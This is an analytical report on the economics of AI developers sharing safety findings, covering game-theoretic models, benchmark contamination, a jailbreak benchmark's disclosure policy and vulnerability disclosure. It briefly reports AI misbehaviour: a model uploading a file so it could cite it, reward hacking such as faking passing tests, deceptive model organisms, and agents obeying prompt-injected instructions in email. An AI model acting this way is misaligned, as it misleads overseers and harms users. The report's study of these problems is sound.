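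The division of spending between firms also matters. Gordon and colleagues work through a case in which one firm must share half of its information and the other a quarter. The firm that shares half spends 6.3, when 8.4 would be best for the pair. The firm that shares a quarter spends 6.9, when 6.4 would be best. The pair would do better if the firm that shares more spent more and the other spent slightly less.

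### Charging each member for the others' losses

Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each firm for the losses its partner suffers. In their example, firm 1 pays 400 if firm 2 has a break-in. Firm 1 also receives a fixed subsidy of 141, which is the loss firm 2 would expect if both firms shared everything and spent the right amount. The same rules apply to firm 2, so each firm treats the other's losses as its own.

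When both firms share everything and spend 91, firm 1 can expect to pay 141 in charges and receive 141 in subsidy, so its total cost is the 233 calculated above. If firm 1 instead shares nothing and cuts its spending to 9, while firm 2 carries on as before, firm 2's chance of a break-in rises from 35% to 52%. This raises firm 1's expected charge to 209 and its total cost to 276. Without the scheme, firm 1 would have saved 24 by making the same change.

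The charges and subsidies cancel out on average when everyone behaves well, so the body needs no outside money. But it must be able to measure what each break-in cost and know how every member's risk depends on spending and sharing. Gordon and colleagues call this an extreme case and warn that poorly designed incentives could encourage break-ins.

AI developers would find it especially hard to put a price on incidents, such as the one in which an OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it had something to cite. In some years, a developer would also have to pay large bills for accidents at other companies that it could not have prevented by sharing information.

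### Sharing only with firms that share back

A cheaper remedy is to make each firm's sharing depend on what the others do. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models firms that interact repeatedly. The model holds security spending fixed, which rules out the form of free-riding described above. Firms have another reason to withhold information in this model, because disclosure damages their reputation and drives away customers.

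In their simplest example, a firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses and pays a fixed cost for disclosing. With six firms, a gain of 1 and a cost of 2, each firm ends up with 3 if all six disclose. A firm that withholds while the other five disclose gets 5, and if nobody discloses, each gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm does better by withholding, no matter what the others do, even though all of them would prefer full disclosure to none. If the firms face this choice only once, none of them discloses.

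If the exchange is repeated and the others would end it in response to withholding, a firm that withholds gains an extra 2 now but loses 3 in every later round. Only a firm that values each round at less than 40% of the round before would gain overall by withholding. This threshold assumes that the others notice at once. A firm can never be sure that another has disclosed everything, but Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain sharing even with unreliable checks. The checks can come from a body that rates each firm's reports, or from the firms themselves if they have a place to tell one another whom they suspect.

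Rivals don't need to be patient to share discoveries if their trades are matched. *Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) models rivals that use the same software and so have the same flaws. The firms decide how much to invest in looking for flaws and then how many of their discoveries to share. A mediator collects both firms' discoveries and controls the exchange, without any payments, so that neither firm loses its competitive advantage. This encourages the firms to look for flaws as well as to share them.

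*A Model for Secure and Mutually Beneficial Software Vulnerability Sharing* (Davidson, Fenn and Cid, 2016) models two firms and lets a flaw hurt one more than the other. A mediator removes the flaws that both firms already know about, then swaps packages of the remaining flaws that both firms accept. The paper also presents an encryption method that does this without a trusted third party. Each firm learns new flaws up to a value agreed in advance, and everything beyond that stays private.

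The method works only if both firms describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. Computer security has standard formats for describing flaws. Prompt injections would be harder to standardise because they are made of ordinary sentences, which an attacker can reword endlessly. Two developers might both know of the same attack without their software detecting the match, or they might trade two wordings of one attack as if they were different attacks.

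### When sharing brings in customers

Gal-Or and Ghose start from demand rather than from the cost of break-ins. Two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security (t) and what fraction of its security information to share (s), and then sets its price. A firm's sales are

a − b1 × own price + b2 × rival's price + B

Here b2 measures how readily customers substitute one product for the other, and B is the effect of security on demand:

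B = own t − k × rival's t + d × rival's t × rival's s − leakage cost

Customers prefer a firm that invests in security, so a firm loses some customers when its rival invests more. The size of this loss depends on k. The third term is the demand spillover. Customers have more confidence in a firm when they know it receives security information from its rival, and d measures how much more they buy as a result.

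The leakage cost is what a firm loses when information about its weaknesses gets out. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that NGSS, a software security company, broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. In the model, a firm's leakage cost rises at an increasing rate as the firm shares more. It falls when the rival shares more, because a leak at the rival sends some of the rival's customers to the firm.

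Sharing therefore affects a firm's own demand only by reducing it through leaks. The benefit, d, goes to the rival. The firm shares because of how the rival will set its price in response.

Suppose each firm's sales are 30 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price, and leave out the cost of security. Each firm charges 20, sells 20 units and earns 400. Now suppose firm 1 shares half of its information. Leakage reduces its demand by 0.75 units, while the spillover increases firm 2's demand by 6. (These figures use d = 0.6, t = 20 and a leakage cost of 3s².) If firm 2 kept its price at 20, firm 1's profit would fall by 15 to 385, which Gal-Or and Ghose call the direct effect. But because demand for its product has risen, firm 2 raises its price to 23.1. Some of its customers then switch to firm 1, which raises its own price to 20.4 and earns 416. The gain of 31 from firm 2's price rise is the strategic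 effect, and it outweighs the direct loss.

| Who shares | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 400 | 400 |
| Firm 1 shares half | 416 | 534 |
| Both share half | 552 | 552 |
| Both share everything | 676 | 676 |

In the sharer's sum, E is negative here, because the sharer profits when its rival's product becomes more attractive. Leakage belongs under X.

The two firms would do best if both shared everything, but neither will share more than half. A firm that shared everything while its rival shared half would earn 534 instead of 552, because the last findings it shared would raise its leakage cost by more than it gained from the rival's higher price. Gal-Or and Ghose prove that firms acting alone generally share and invest less than they would if they coordinated to maximise joint profit, and that even coordinated firms share and invest less than is best for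 society.

Firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because the strategic effect depends on customers moving between the firms. If b2 is zero, firm 2's price doesn't affect firm 1, so firm 1 gains nothing by sharing and shares nothing. In this example, the best fraction to share happens to equal b2, so a firm shares half its information when b2 is 0.5 and 80% when it is 0.8. Tsoy and Konstantinov found the opposite for training data, where closer rivals were less willing to share.

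Large firms share more because each improvement in demand applies to more sales. For the same reason, they invest more in security, which gives them more information to share. Gal-Or and Ghose find that when an established firm commits to a high level of sharing before a competitor enters, the newcomer shares more too, and both earn more than if they had decided simultaneously.

The argument depends on d being positive. Suppose instead that news of the exchange makes customers nervous about the whole product, so firm 1's sharing reduces firm 2's demand by 6. Firm 2 cuts its price to 16.7, and firm 1's profit falls to 353. The direct and strategic effects are both losses, and neither firm shares anything.

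The strategic effect also explains why competition authorities might take an interest. The firms in the model never discuss prices, but sharing still raises them. Customers get something in exchange, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing leaves society better off. They want the law to let firms coordinate what they share but not their prices. An AI accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) says this may raise antitrust concerns even though the commitments are about safety controls. Its model supports treating agreements on safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output.

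### Why the models disagree about investment

Gordon and colleagues find that a firm spends less on security when it receives information, while Gal-Or and Ghose find that it invests more. In the introduction to a later paper, *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers*, Ghose and Hausken (2006) compare these results with a third model, by Hausken, in which information replaces investment, as it does in Gordon and colleagues' model.

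Part of the disagreement is about what counts as investment. Gordon and colleagues count the money a firm spends. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the investment variable t can stand for the level of security a firm reaches, and they assume that a rival's information makes each further step cheaper. A firm can spend less and still become more secure, as in Gordon and colleagues' example, where spending falls from 9 to 4 and the risk halves.

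The models also differ in what a firm is protecting. Gordon and colleagues fix the loss from a break-in at L, so a firm that has received help gains less from its own efforts. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing brings in customers who pay higher prices, so each improvement in security earns more than before and the firm wants more security.

Gal-Or and Ghose's result weakens in an extension of their model, where shared information also lowers the rival's cost on every sale and the rival therefore cuts its price. In the example above, if full sharing would cut the rival's cost per sale by 6, firm 1 would share only a quarter of its information. If it would cut that cost by 12 or more, firm 1 would share nothing. A rival AI developer would save in this way if a shared fix reduced the refunds it paid for misdirected agents. Whether a developer gains by sharing a fix therefore depends on whether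 the fix does more to raise demand for the rival's product or to lower the rival's cost per sale.

The prediction also depends on whether the firms' knowledge overlaps. Ghose and Hausken model two hackers who could tell each other about a company's weaknesses. If sharing only gives each hacker what the other already knows, neither shares, because doing so strengthens a competitor. They do share if combining their knowledge produces something new. In the model, this extra benefit is proportional to the product of the two contributions, so it is larger for contributions of 5 and 5 (a product of 25) than for 2 and 8 (a product of 16). Two AI developers could be in a similar position if one understands an attack and the other has a good way of detecting it.

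Liu, Ji and Mookerjee made a similar distinction between the kinds of assets firms protect in a 2011 paper (abstract in Schneier (2011), *Sharing Security Information and the Prisoner's Dilemma*). If the firms' information assets complement each other, the firms share security knowledge without outside encouragement, but still invest too little. If the assets are substitutes, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, and even if a planner persuades them to share, they may invest too little or too much.

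### How well the models fit AI developers

The quantities in the two models have rough counterparts in AI.

| In the models | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Security spending (x or t) | Red-teaming, safety training and monitoring |
| Fraction shared (θ or s) | The proportion of its findings that it passes on in a usable form |
| Loss from a break-in (L) | Compensation, lost business and delays after a serious incident |
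| Leakage cost | Customers who leave when a flaw reported in confidence becomes public |
| Demand spillover (d) | Extra sales because customers know that the developer receives its rivals' findings |
| Substitutability (b2) | How readily customers switch between models |

Nobody can simply look up these values. Even for ordinary computer security, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017) found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, and that evidence to test this assumption is often missing.

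Free-riding of the kind Gordon and colleagues describe requires the recipient to cut its own safety work. A developer that works until its model meets a fixed standard fits this description, because each outside finding leaves it less to do. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's standards suggests that at least some safety work is done this way. A developer with a red team of fixed size will probably move the team to other problems instead, in which case its rivals lose nothing by having helped.

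In the model, each firm learns how much the other will share before it decides what to spend. A single attack report that arrives halfway through the year is unlikely to change anyone's budget, so this motive for withholding should be weak for one-off disclosures and stronger for a permanent pool whose members come to rely on one another. The danger is probably greatest for basic research, which is expensive at the start and easy for others to use afterwards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that, for these reasons, developers are probably doing too little exploratory safety research.

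The sign of d is hard to guess. A company hesitant to let an AI agent read its email might go ahead after an announcement that the leading developers exchange attacks and fixes. But a customer who had never heard of prompt injection might learn of it from the same announcement and cancel. Large business customers seem more likely to be reassured. For findings that customers never hear about, d is zero. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the developer then shares nothing, because there is no strategic effect to offset the risk of leaks.

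Both models have only two firms, while the Frontier Model Forum's exchange has six. If six firms follow the rule in the first table, each sharing half of its information, and no two firms learn the same thing, each spends 28.6 instead of 100. A firm that withholds can cut its spending to 16.7, saving 12, but it would lose 71 if the exchange broke down. With two firms, it would save 17 and risk losing 33. A larger exchange gives a withholder more to lose, but also makes withholding harder to spot. Six is still few enough for members to notice who never contributes. Having fewer competitors may also help in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, where the return on both investment and sharing rises as the number of firms in the industry falls.

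Developers replace their AI models every few months, and neither economic model accounts for this. Gal-Or and Ghose explicitly ignore how long it takes a firm that has already invested to become secure. If a recipient needs two months to train a fix into an AI model that it will replace in four, the finding does much less for its security, its costs and its customers' confidence than the economic models assume. A recipient also has to keep testing, because each new AI model may have flaws that no rival has seen. But rapid replacement also helps sustain sharing, because developers always have new findings to exchange and can soon retaliate against one that withholds. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead.

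Developers whose models have few weaknesses in common would gain less from sharing security information, but their incentive to break a sharing agreement would fall by a larger proportion. When two firms would each spend 100 alone and each can use a fraction θ of the other's information, sharing saves each firm 100 × θ/(1 + θ). A firm that withholds its own information while the other shares saves a further 100 × θ²/(1 + θ). If the firms share half their information and all of it is usable, these amounts are 33.3 and 16.7. If only 40% of what they share applies to the other firm's models, θ drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the amounts become 16.7 and 3.3. The benefit of sharing falls by half, and the extra gain from withholding falls by four fifths.

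Ghose and Hausken point out that all of these models, including their own, measure information on a single scale. The models therefore leave out an easy way to cheat. An AI developer that had promised its partners half of its hundred findings could send them fifty variations on a familiar attack and keep the fifty findings that nobody else had.

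## Which safety findings stop working once others know them?

A fix still works after a developer shares it with a rival, though the developer may lose customers. Findings that stop working once others know them have secrecy-dependent value, S. An exam paper has this kind of value. Any number of schools can use it on the same morning, so it is non-rival in Romer's sense, but no school can use it again once next year's pupils have studied it. How much a developer loses by sharing such a finding depends on who learns it and what they do with it.

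### Tests that models have already seen

Developers train their models on text, much of it from the web, that can include questions from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways the questions can get in as files copied from a benchmark's public repository, blog posts and worked solutions, practice material that resembles the questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. When a model has trained on such material, its score partly measures memory. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

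OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024. It later stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models had been trained on some of the tasks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. However, the tasks came from public code, so the models could have learned many of the fixes even if the benchmark had never existed. OpenAI also found serious faults in 59% of the 138 difficult tasks it audited.

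*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

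The researchers recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those questions without having memorized them. But the method misses questions that a model has learned from but cannot reproduce. None of the four models reproduced anything from MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, so publication does not always lead to detectable copying.

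Training on the test prompts could also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of attack prompts it has never seen, and model B to 12%. If 60% of the test prompts were in model A's training data and it now refuses all of those, its measured failure rate is 40% of 20%, or 8%. Model A then appears safer than model B, although it is still more vulnerable to new attack prompts.

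The owner of a test loses less than this if it can keep the prompts out of its own training data. If a rival trains on attack prompts that a developer gave it, the developer can no longer use those prompts to compare the two companies' models, but it can still test its own. Publication does more damage because the prompts spread across the web and can end up in the training data for the developer's next model. OpenAI reuses its fixed sets of tasks on later models, so it benefits directly from keeping them private.

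A confidential pool falls in between. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access may reach training data indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output. Scoring rules can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, is to harmonise a melody for four voices. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list the task's instructions, gave the range of notes allowed for each voice, which appeared only in the hidden tests. Asked in this way, the model showed signs of knowing the hidden tests in 52% of tasks, according to an automated judge, compared with 9% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

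A developer that receives a thousand successful attacks can train on 800 and keep 200 for testing. Testing on those 200 will show how well the model resists attacks of the same kind, but perhaps little else. When researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro altered versions of 89 familiar programming tasks, its success rate dropped from 84% to 68%, though the altered tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop.

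### How MLCommons divides its jailbreak test

MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, had to decide how much of a safety test to publish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) tests models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse to do. The researchers sent 264 prompts about harmful subjects to eight open-weight models, then sent the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% with the rewritten prompts.

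| | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how they work | The specific attacks, exact prompts, templates and code |
| Scoring | The rubric, the rules for violations and measured error rates | The models that act as judges, their prompts and decision thresholds |
| Results | Each model's overall grade, and results by type of harm or attack for all models together | Each model's results by type of harm or attack, with full records |

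Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the prompts. Attackers could reuse them, and developers could train on them, which would raise scores without making models more robust. If the judge were public, a developer could similarly adjust its model's answers until they passed. Under the policy, developers learn in general terms how their models failed and which safety property was affected, but do not receive the test items.

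MLCommons is holding back the detailed results partly for secrecy and partly because the automated judge still makes more errors than it wants, and it will not publish results this sensitive without reliable margins of error. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all the models.

The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so what MLCommons keeps secret is largely which ones it chose and how it worded them. A developer that trained its model against every published technique would deserve its high score, but one that trained on the exact prompts might score just as well and learn little about its model's real weaknesses.

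Withholding the prompts makes the results harder to check. JailbreakBench, another benchmark, makes open release a condition of submission so that others can repeat the tests. MLCommons instead reserves its records for auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed the attacks. Its general safety benchmark uses a simpler compromise, with a public set of prompts for practice and a private set for the official test.

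A developer could likewise publish easy test questions as examples of what it tests for and keep the hard ones private. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, so much of what a contaminated test can still measure depends on its hardest questions.

### Detection methods and knowledge of attackers

Suppose a developer notices that one group of attackers sets up its accounts in an unusual way. The observation is useful only until the attackers find out what gives them away and change it. Telling a rival developer about the pattern doesn't make it less useful, as long as the rival keeps it secret. The rival can look for the same accounts on its own service, and it may see activity that the first developer can't.

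Hardly anyone publishes figures on how quickly such methods stop working once others know them. In a roughly parallel case, MLCommons publishes its rules for what counts as a violation but not the thresholds its judge uses to flag one. Someone who knew the thresholds could write answers that stayed just inside them.

The main risk in telling a rival is that the information will leak. If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking it, telling five carries a 23% risk (1 − 0.95⁵). Even a discreet rival can reduce S a little by acting on the information. If companies keep closing accounts of a certain kind, the attackers will eventually work out why, and probably sooner if two companies are doing it.

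None of this holds if the rival is the attacker, which is conceivable when someone tries to copy a model by collecting its answers. Developers already exchange information about such attempts.

### Flaws that nobody has repaired yet

Software companies usually handle unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure, which Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who usually have 90 days to repair it before the finder publishes the details. This works best if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

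Suppose attackers would do damage L if they knew about a flaw before a fix was ready, and the chance that they would find it themselves in that time is p. If early publication guarantees that they learn of the flaw, secrecy prevents (1 − p) × L of damage on average. If L is 100, secrecy prevents 99 when p is 1% and about 67 when p is one third.

Older estimates suggest that p was low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a study in which the research organisation RAND examined a private collection of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The chance that someone else would find a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. The collection was small and may have been unusual. Herr and Ablon also stress in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rate depends on the period a researcher chooses.

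Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted how often different people reported the same flaw, using records of more than 2,600 flaws. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. The rate may be higher than RAND's partly because many people were searching the same popular products for rewards. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, found that people rediscovered severe flaws more often than less severe ones, so the most damaging flaws may also be the hardest to keep secret.

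AI seems to have raised these rates considerably. In April 2026, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws during the embargo, the period when those who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret (Lang, 2026). The following month, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba estimated that perhaps a third of its valid security flaws were arriving in more than one report, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026). These are impressions from two projects, and neither gives an annual rate to compare with RAND's.

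*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheap AI models could find software flaws that a more elaborate AI system had already found. The researchers work for the security company AISLE. They chose 95 flaws credited to AISLE's system and ran ten cheap models on the vulnerable code. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which removes much of the difficulty of searching a large program. The result shows that someone with a modest budget could find many of these flaws, but not how often people would find them in practice.

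The chance of rediscovery also depends on how many flaws there are. If an outsider finds 500 flaws at random, the chance that a particular secret flaw is among them is 5% in a program with 10,000 flaws and 50% in a program with 1,000. People who use similar AI models will probably find the same flaws more often than they would by chance.

Flaws in AI models may be easier to rediscover than flaws in code, because attackers can use ordinary language and many wordings may exploit the same weakness. If so, a developer gains less from keeping such a flaw secret for long, but it still has good reason to delay publication until it has retrained its model.

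### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could protect their own software and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the programme to study what happens when some firms suddenly become much better at finding flaws.

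The study compares 13 firms with access, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. It covers the six months before the launch and the six months after. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any difference in growth after April measures the effect of access.

Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. The same analysis with a made-up launch date one year earlier showed no such effect. The Chinese firms are much smaller on average and follow different disclosure rules, so Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from other countries. That comparison shows an increase of about 40%, but it ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

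The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws found by its own staff each month to publishing 32. Outside researchers, who look for flaws in companies' software in return for rewards, had no access to the model. Compared with researchers who had not worked on the Glasswing firms' software, those who had previously worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. Part of the 57% may reflect a decline that began before the launch. Total outside reports to the Glasswing firms still roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers.

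This pattern fits the idea that a secret loses value when others are likely to discover it. An outside researcher earns nothing for a flaw the company has already found, so experienced researchers had a reason to search elsewhere. However, the study does not record which flaws more than one person found, so it cannot be used to calculate a rediscovery rate.

The study provides even less evidence about sharing, because it does not compare firms that shared their findings with firms that kept them secret. Anthropic gave these firms access to a tool, and each firm used it to search for flaws. AI developers could have either better search tools or shared findings without the other.

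The results on attacks are more useful for judging how much harm publication does. The Glasswing firms published far more flaws than before, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group. The data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. Companies generally publish flaws together with fixes, so this is mild evidence that publishing fixed flaws does little harm, and no evidence about publishing unfixed ones.

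### Findings that keep working

The root cause of a safety problem usually remains useful after everyone knows it. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent obeys hidden instructions because training never taught it to distinguish the user's requests from text on a web page. If the developer publishes this explanation, others can correct their own training too. Publishing the explanation doesn't spoil a test as publishing the test prompts would, because a developer that acts on the explanation makes its model safer.

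Fixes also tend to keep working after they're disclosed, though this depends on the kind of fix. If an agent can't send email without the user's approval, attackers gain little from knowing the rule. But a filter that blocks certain phrases is a detection method, and attackers who know the phrases will avoid them.

A published fix can also show attackers what was wrong. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview used public fixes to write working attacks on web browsers within hours. Users who have installed the fix are safe from those attacks, but everyone else is in more danger than before. Public records don't yet show that the time between disclosure and attack has generally shortened. Even so, Bagnall argues that it is more important for everyone to install fixes at the same time because it is easy to work backwards from them.

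AI developers that run their models on their own computers can fix a flaw for all their customers at once by updating the model. They cannot do that for open-weight models, since anyone may still be running an old copy. Rivals with the same flaw are also exposed until they repair it, which is a reason to warn them before publishing the finding.

An incident timeline records what has already happened, so sharing it cannot make it less accurate or less useful. OpenAI can still learn from the case of the model that uploaded a file in order to cite it, even though the case is now public. The developer may need to remove details of how its monitoring caught the problem, because they reveal its detection methods.

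The table gives a rough size for S in each case, assuming that rivals and pool members try to keep what they learn confidential, and that the developer has already fixed the flaw unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Kind of finding | One rival | Confidential pool | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts and scoring details | Small: the test no longer gives a fair comparison with that rival | Moderate: more chances to reach training data | **Large** |
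| Detection methods and knowledge of attackers | Small, unless the rival is the attacker | Small to moderate: more chances of a leak | **Large** |
| Unrepaired flaw | Small | Moderate | **Large**, but smaller if others would soon find it |
| Root cause | None | None | Small |
| Fix that works even when attackers know about it | None | None | Small, but larger if many users have not installed it |
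| Incident timeline without monitoring details | None | None | None |

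## Is a developer better off when its rivals are safer?

A developer that explains the root cause of a flaw to its rivals loses no value that depends on secrecy, but the rivals' models become safer. As a result, the developer may lose customers (E), but it may also avoid the consequences of an accident that a rival would otherwise have had (H).

### Who pays for a safer model

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a market rewards safety when customers know how safe each product is, because they then avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. But customers can't inspect a complex machine-learning model any more than they can inspect aviation software, so they may learn about its faults only from accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives Ford as an example of a company that expected no reward for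 safety. Its president liked to say, "Safety doesn't sell," and in the 1960s, while imports were taking a growing share of American car sales, the company set out to design and build a new model in 25 months.

Safety research can benefit a company in other ways. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into research areas. For each area, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful.

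Training on human feedback can do more than one of these. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult anyone. Work on improving human feedback made up 39% of the papers. Only one paper dealt with "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers make deceptive to study them, and none dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to become much more interested in either area. Since that count, Anthropic has published work on models that pretend to share their developer's aims.

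If companies simply hid whatever was commercially useful, human feedback should have been among the topics with the fewest published papers. However, Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out unpublished work. A company could have published only a third of its research on human feedback and everything it knew about deception, and still have published mostly on human feedback.

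### Safety hoarding

The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a developer's decision to delay publishing important safety research for commercial reasons. It suggests seven possible motives, which involve different gains and losses from sharing.

| Possible motive | Part of the sum |
|---|---|
| Customers choose the developer because it is "the only safe lab" | E |
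| The technique also makes models more useful | E |
| The developer could comply first if regulation became stricter | E |
| Rivals could use the research to make their models more capable | E |
| Publication would earn more credit later, when the public cares more about safety | R |
| The technique is too expensive to use, and the developer would face criticism for not using it | X |
| The research draws attention to a problem that nobody has solved | X |

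Most of this is speculation, as the essay's author acknowledges. The author is confident that the leading developers keep some safety research to themselves but much less confident about why. The evidence about motives comes mainly from a few current and former employees, whose experiences differ, and from a study of self-driving car companies. The author thinks ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished work, such as that papers take time to write and many improvements are small.

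The first motive also has a weakness, because a developer may have to publicise its safety work to profit from it. A developer that publishes its technique loses its technical lead but may keep its reputation as the safe lab for some time.

A developer might keep a safety technique secret so that it can comply with a strict rule before its rivals, but it gains from this only if the rule takes effect before they catch up. If complying first would be worth 100 and there is a 20% chance that the rule takes effect in time, secrecy is worth 20 on average. A regulator is also unlikely to require something it doesn't know to be possible, so a developer that hopes to profit from a strict rule may have to reveal that its technique exists, though not how it works.

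The usefulness motive is probably the strongest of the seven. The essay's example is a method that reliably reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted. A coding model that fakes a successful test is both a safety problem and a bad product. Customers notice every day whether a model does this, so a rival that received the method would become a stronger competitor.

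*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how such everyday failures affect competitors. In the main version, one developer supplies a model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Accidents increase with sales, so they raise an agency's cost per sale. Additional safety training reduces accidents.

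The model uses the same kind of competition as Tsoy and Konstantinov's earlier work on data sharing, so a firm earns more when its rival's costs are higher. Suppose two agencies each have a cost per sale equal to 40% of the highest price any customer would pay, and accidents then raise the second agency's cost to 50%. The first agency's profit rises by 2% if the two services are very different (γ = 0.1), by 11% if they are partly similar (γ = 0.5) and by 29% if they are nearly identical (γ = 0.9).

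Part of what an agency gains from safety training comes at its competitors' expense. Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it can negotiate don't capture the full benefit to the agencies.

If the competing firms were AI developers instead of travel agencies, each would have a reason to leave its rivals' flaws unrepaired. But Tsoy explicitly limits the model to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophic risks. Tsoy assumes that an accident hurts only the agency whose chatbot caused it, so H is zero.

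### When a rival's accident hurts everyone

Customers who hear about an accident may blame the company or the technology. If they blame the company, its competitors gain customers. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which was easy to blame on xAI alone. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that the incident may have been good for safety, because embarrassing but limited failures put pressure on companies to improve.

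Suppose instead that a rival's agent reads a hidden instruction in an email and sends a customer's savings to a criminal. Customers of other developers might reasonably wonder whether their own agents would do the same. Some would stop using agents. Politicians might respond with rules for the whole industry, which Askell and colleagues list among the downsides of releasing unsafe products. In the worst case, an accident could do so much damage that other developers would suffer as badly as if they had caused it themselves.

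Leaving aside the return from sharing, secrecy and exposure, a developer gains by sharing a finding if

fall in the chance of shared harm × the sharer's own loss from that harm > E

In the earlier example of two firms that cut their costs, E was 23. How far the chance of harm must fall to make up for this depends on what the sharer stands to lose.

| Sharer's loss if the harm occurs | Fall in its chance needed to break even |
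|---|---|
| 100 | 23 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.23 percentage points |

After sharing, the firm in that example earns 121 per period, so a loss of 100 is most of one period's profit, and a loss of 1,000 is about eight periods' profit. A loss of 10,000 is more than 80 periods' profit, probably more than the company is worth. Askell and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. The last row therefore applies mainly to a developer whose leaders care about the harm itself as well as the company's share of it.

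Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flaw in the rival's agent will cause an accident that costs the sharer 1,000. If the fix would prevent 60% of such accidents, sharing it reduces the chance by 2.4 percentage points. That is worth 24 to the sharer, slightly more than the 23 it loses by sharing.

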